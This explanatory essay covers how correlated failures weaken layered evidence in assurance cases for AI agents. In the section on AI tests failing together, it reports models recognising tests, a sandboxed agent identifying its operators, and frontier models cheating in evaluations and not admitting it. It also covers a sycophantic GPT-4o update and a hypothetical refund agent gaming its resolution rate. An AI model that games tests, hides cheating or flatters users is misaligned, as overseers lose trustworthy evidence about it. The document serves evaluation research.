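The flaw nearly triples the remaining doubt, and the shop could not discover it by checking each test separately. It has to measure how often both tests miss the same bad agent. It could make 50 faulty copies of the agent, each with a different rule deleted or altered, and run both tests on all of them. If each test passes ten of the copies and the tests are independent, about two copies should pass both. Five or six would suggest a shared flaw. The copies may not fail in the ways a real agent does, so a low count is weaker evidence of independence than a high count is of a shared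 flaw.

### Arguments with more than one leg

In safety engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one claim with separate lines of evidence. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs for the software that shuts down the reactor. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) noted that engineers had used such arguments for years without a formal theory of how much confidence the second leg added.

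They treated each leg as some evidence plus an assumption. In their main example, the evidence gives 90% confidence in the claim if the assumption is true, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. They cautiously treated the claim as false if the assumption is false, so one leg gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% confidence. More evidence of the same kind could never raise this above 90%. For the shop, the assumption might be that simulated customers behave like real ones, and running ten times as many simulations would not support it.

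If the two legs' assumptions are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are false, and a second leg of equal strength raises confidence to 89.1%. If that chance is 5%, confidence is 85.5%. If it is 10%, the assumptions are either both true or both false, and confidence is 81%, the same as with one leg. These figures stay below 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood assigned no extra confidence to the claim when both legs were sound. If they instead treated the claim as certain in that case, two independent legs would give 97.2%, though they thought this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

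Combining different kinds of evidence did better in their examples. They paired testing with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The proof gives certainty if the specification is right, and they again put the chance that it is wrong at 10%. Testing alone gives 81% confidence, the proof alone gives 90%, and the two together give 98.1% if the assumptions are independent. The shop can make a similar but more modest argument for its payment tool. A programmer can show from the code that the tool never sends more than £200 at once, however realistic or unrealistic the simulated customers are.

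But full independence is rare. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that discovering one false assumption should make engineers less sure of the others, because it suggests they don't understand the system well. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world checked one another's work and still overestimated the accuracy of their figures.

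### When good news lowers confidence

A long enough run of passes can become a reason for suspicion. If the shop keeps adding tests with the same shared flaw, the ten bad agents that pass because of it would pass every test. A good agent fails one test in ten, so only about 89 of the 900 good agents would pass 22 tests in a row. An agent that passed all 22 would therefore have a 10 in 99 chance of being bad, slightly higher than before any testing. That chance is lowest after two tests, at 1.5%.

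Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found the same effect in a more detailed model. It has a testing leg, which relies on an oracle to recognise failures, and a proof leg, which relies on a specification. The model represents an expert's beliefs about all of these as probabilities. With some plausible beliefs, doubt about the claim falls from 12% with either leg alone to 4.5% with both.

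With other starting beliefs, favourable evidence can lower an expert's confidence in a claim. In one example, the expert starts out 99.6% confident that the software fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. After the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

The expert thought that the software, if its specification was right, would probably fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate would satisfy the claim, but it would also produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests, so seeing none was surprising. A broken oracle would easily explain the result, because Littlewood and Wright assume that a broken oracle never reports a failure. The chance that the oracle was broken therefore rose from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believed that a team with a broken oracle had probably got the specification wrong, and that software built to a wrong specification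 would be far less reliable.

Adding a second leg can have a similar effect. In another example, testing alone raises confidence from 80% to 99.96% and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it only to 96.7%. The expert thought almost all software contained some fault, so a proof against a correct specification should succeed only about 1% of the time. A proof against a wrong specification would, by assumption, always succeed. The successful proof therefore made a wrong specification, and so a bad system, much more likely.

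Littlewood and Wright searched for these examples by computer, and admit that some of the beliefs in them look unrealistic. They take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation. The practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the shop's own staff misstate the refund policy in 2% of conversations and the grader finds no mistakes in 5,000 of the agent's, somebody should test the grader on a few conversations with known mistakes before relying on the result. If the grader catches them, it becomes much less plausible that the grader is simply missing the agent's mistakes, and the clean run again counts as evidence that the agent is reliable.

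### What makes AI tests fail together

Tests of different types can share a grader. The shop might use one language model to grade its simulated conversations, the red team's transcripts and the weekly sample of live conversations. If this model doesn't flag "Your neighbour ordered the same kettle" as a leak of personal information, all three tests will miss leaks like this one. A second grading model helps only if it makes different mistakes. A person should also read some of the transcripts.

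Shared data causes the same problem. The shop rebuilt its test conversations from five months of chat records. If it also used those records to write the agent's instructions and adjust the message filter, the agent and filter will both do well on customers from those months, but the results won't show how they handle anyone else. If the same staff labelled all the records, any misunderstanding they have of the refund policy will affect every test.

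A model that recognises tests could defeat several at once by behaving well whenever it suspects one. Anthropic's November audit found signs of such recognition more often than in earlier models. An agent may also work out much more than whether it is being tested. AISI reported in April 2026 that it had run an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Both findings make it risky to treat two artificial tests as independent.

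The shop's simulations might be easy to recognise too. If every invented customer opened an account on the same day, an agent could tell them from real ones, both in the simulated conversations and in the red team's test environment. Reading live conversations would avoid this problem.

Cheating can also make a whole set of tests unreliable. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried, unprompted, to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. Common methods included looking for solutions online and probing the test software for answers. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates for five models ran from 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs. The rates did not consistently rise or fall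 with model capability. They count only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher, and many of the attempts may have failed.

AISI found that models, when asked what they had done, did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. The score, the self-report and the written reasoning all come from the model under test, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and it knows of no cheating in them that went undetected. This is reassuring about those results, although nobody can count the cases that reviewers missed.

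The refund agent might cheat by closing a difficult case as "resolved" to improve its resolution rate. Asking the agent whether the customer was satisfied would add little evidence. The shop could instead check a record the agent doesn't write, such as whether the same customer came back within a week.

### When results disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. The update did well in the standard evaluations and the user trial, but it made some expert testers uneasy. OpenAI considered holding it back because of the testers' impressions, but decided to launch because the users who had tried it liked it.

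The user trial was poor evidence of whether the model was too agreeable. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. In the trial, it looked at ratings again, along with which answers users preferred and how much they used the model. Users' liking for flattery could therefore have both helped cause the problem and improved the trial's results.

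Two good results should not outweigh one bad one just because there are more of them, as some invented figures show. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the update was seriously sycophantic, and that the three results were otherwise independent.

| Result | How likely if sycophantic | How likely if not | Chance of sycophancy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations look good | 90% | 90% | 10% |
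| Trial users like the model | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Some expert testers are uneasy | 50% | 10% | 42% |

The evaluations change nothing, because they didn't test for sycophancy and a sycophantic model would pass them just as easily. The trial slightly increases the doubt. The testers' unease affects the conclusion most, because it is the only result that distinguishes well between the two possibilities.

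The 10% in the last row is the weak point, because testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those models, their unease would carry no information. The newsletter Interconnects was sympathetic to OpenAI on this point, observing that it is very hard to notice what is wrong with a model and that relying on such judgements feels risky. A company can reduce that risk by recording testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them later with what happened.

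Instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it while someone wrote a test for the suspected fault. A delay of a few days would have been minor for a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.

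### Putting a number on overall confidence

If people can calculate the effect of two tests, they might hope to calculate their confidence in a whole assurance case. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that assessing risk properly requires putting a number on that confidence.

For example, the shop's tests support a limit of about 0.6 wrong payments a month, provided that the test conversations are a fair sample. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they aren't, and that the agent would then wrongly pay 10% of the 300 requests that need judgement, or 30 a month. The overall average could be as high as 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 30, or about 2.1 a month. Most of that comes from doubt about the sample, which the 0.6 limit doesn't include. But the shop has no data to support the 5%, and critics of quantified confidence object to this kind of input.

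Some doubts can be included in the calculation with reasonable support. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to recognise German stop signs. The car may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence that it stays within that limit. If there are no other complications, the software must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images to meet this target.

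Kläs and colleagues then add the complications one at a time:

- The car may be outside the conditions it was tested for, perhaps because it has crossed into France. If this happens 0.05% of the time, and the engineers assume the worst whenever it does, the miss rate that the tests must support falls to 0.15%.
- A monitor that catches at least 30% of the misses while the car is driving relaxes the requirement to 0.21%.
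- A GPS check that detects most trips abroad relaxes it further, to 0.25%.
- If 0.1% of the test images may have the wrong label, the requirement tightens again, to 0.15%.

Label errors alone would cut the permitted number of misses from under 149 to under 64. The shop can make the same adjustment. If staff might have misjudged one test conversation in 1,000, its 0.21% limit rises by 0.1 percentage points in the worst case. The expected number of wrong payments then rises from about 0.6 to 0.9 a month, which only just supports the claim of at most one a month.

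This method puts a bound on a failure rate. The engineers can measure several of its inputs, but others, such as how often the car will leave its intended conditions, still depend partly on expert judgement. The method doesn't calculate how confident anyone should be in the whole argument.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven judgements, all of which have to be right. Multiplying illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90% for each judgement gives only 17% confidence in the claim.

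To reach 95%, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven judgements, because a total doubt of at most 5%, split equally, allows about 0.7% for each. The shop's case has 13 branches, so it would need about 99.6% for each. Splitting a claim into more steps also lowers the result, because each step adds doubt, even when the extra steps make the argument clearer. Analysts can adjust the result upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

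They propose getting the individual probabilities by asking language models to act as a panel of experts. This is easier to repeat than a discussion among human experts, but a repeatable answer may still be wrong. Models that learned from much the same text may also share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be another example of tests that fail together.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying to do so improved the case. For instance, rough numbers can show which doubt to investigate first. In their example, settling a doubt about whether monitoring would detect an attack raises confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, while settling one about switching the AI off raises it only to 20%.

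The main critics, Graydon and Holloway of NASA, examined 12 proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). They knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The people proposing a technique usually presented an example in which it produced a plausible answer, but seldom tested it in a controlled experiment or against historical cases. Such an example is weak support, because the same technique could produce an absurd answer elsewhere.

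Supporters have refined their methods since then. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat probability as one of four ways to examine a case, alongside its logic, the attempts to refute it and the risks that remain. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they propose a newer method that treats claims differently according to how independent they are. This addresses a weakness of simple multiplication, but it doesn't supply the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for. Researchers could run one by having several teams calculate their confidence in the same finished cases, some with faults hidden from the teams, and checking whether the faulty cases got lower figures.

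Until someone does, the shop has good reason to calculate limits from things it can count and to use rough probabilities only to decide which doubts to work on first. Its release document could give the limit as 0.9 wrong payments a month, allowing for possible labelling errors, and state beside it that the limit holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample. The person approving the release can then judge that condition directly. If the shop instead included a guess about the condition in a single figure, such as 93% confidence that the agent is fit for use, nobody could tell how much of the 93% came from testing.
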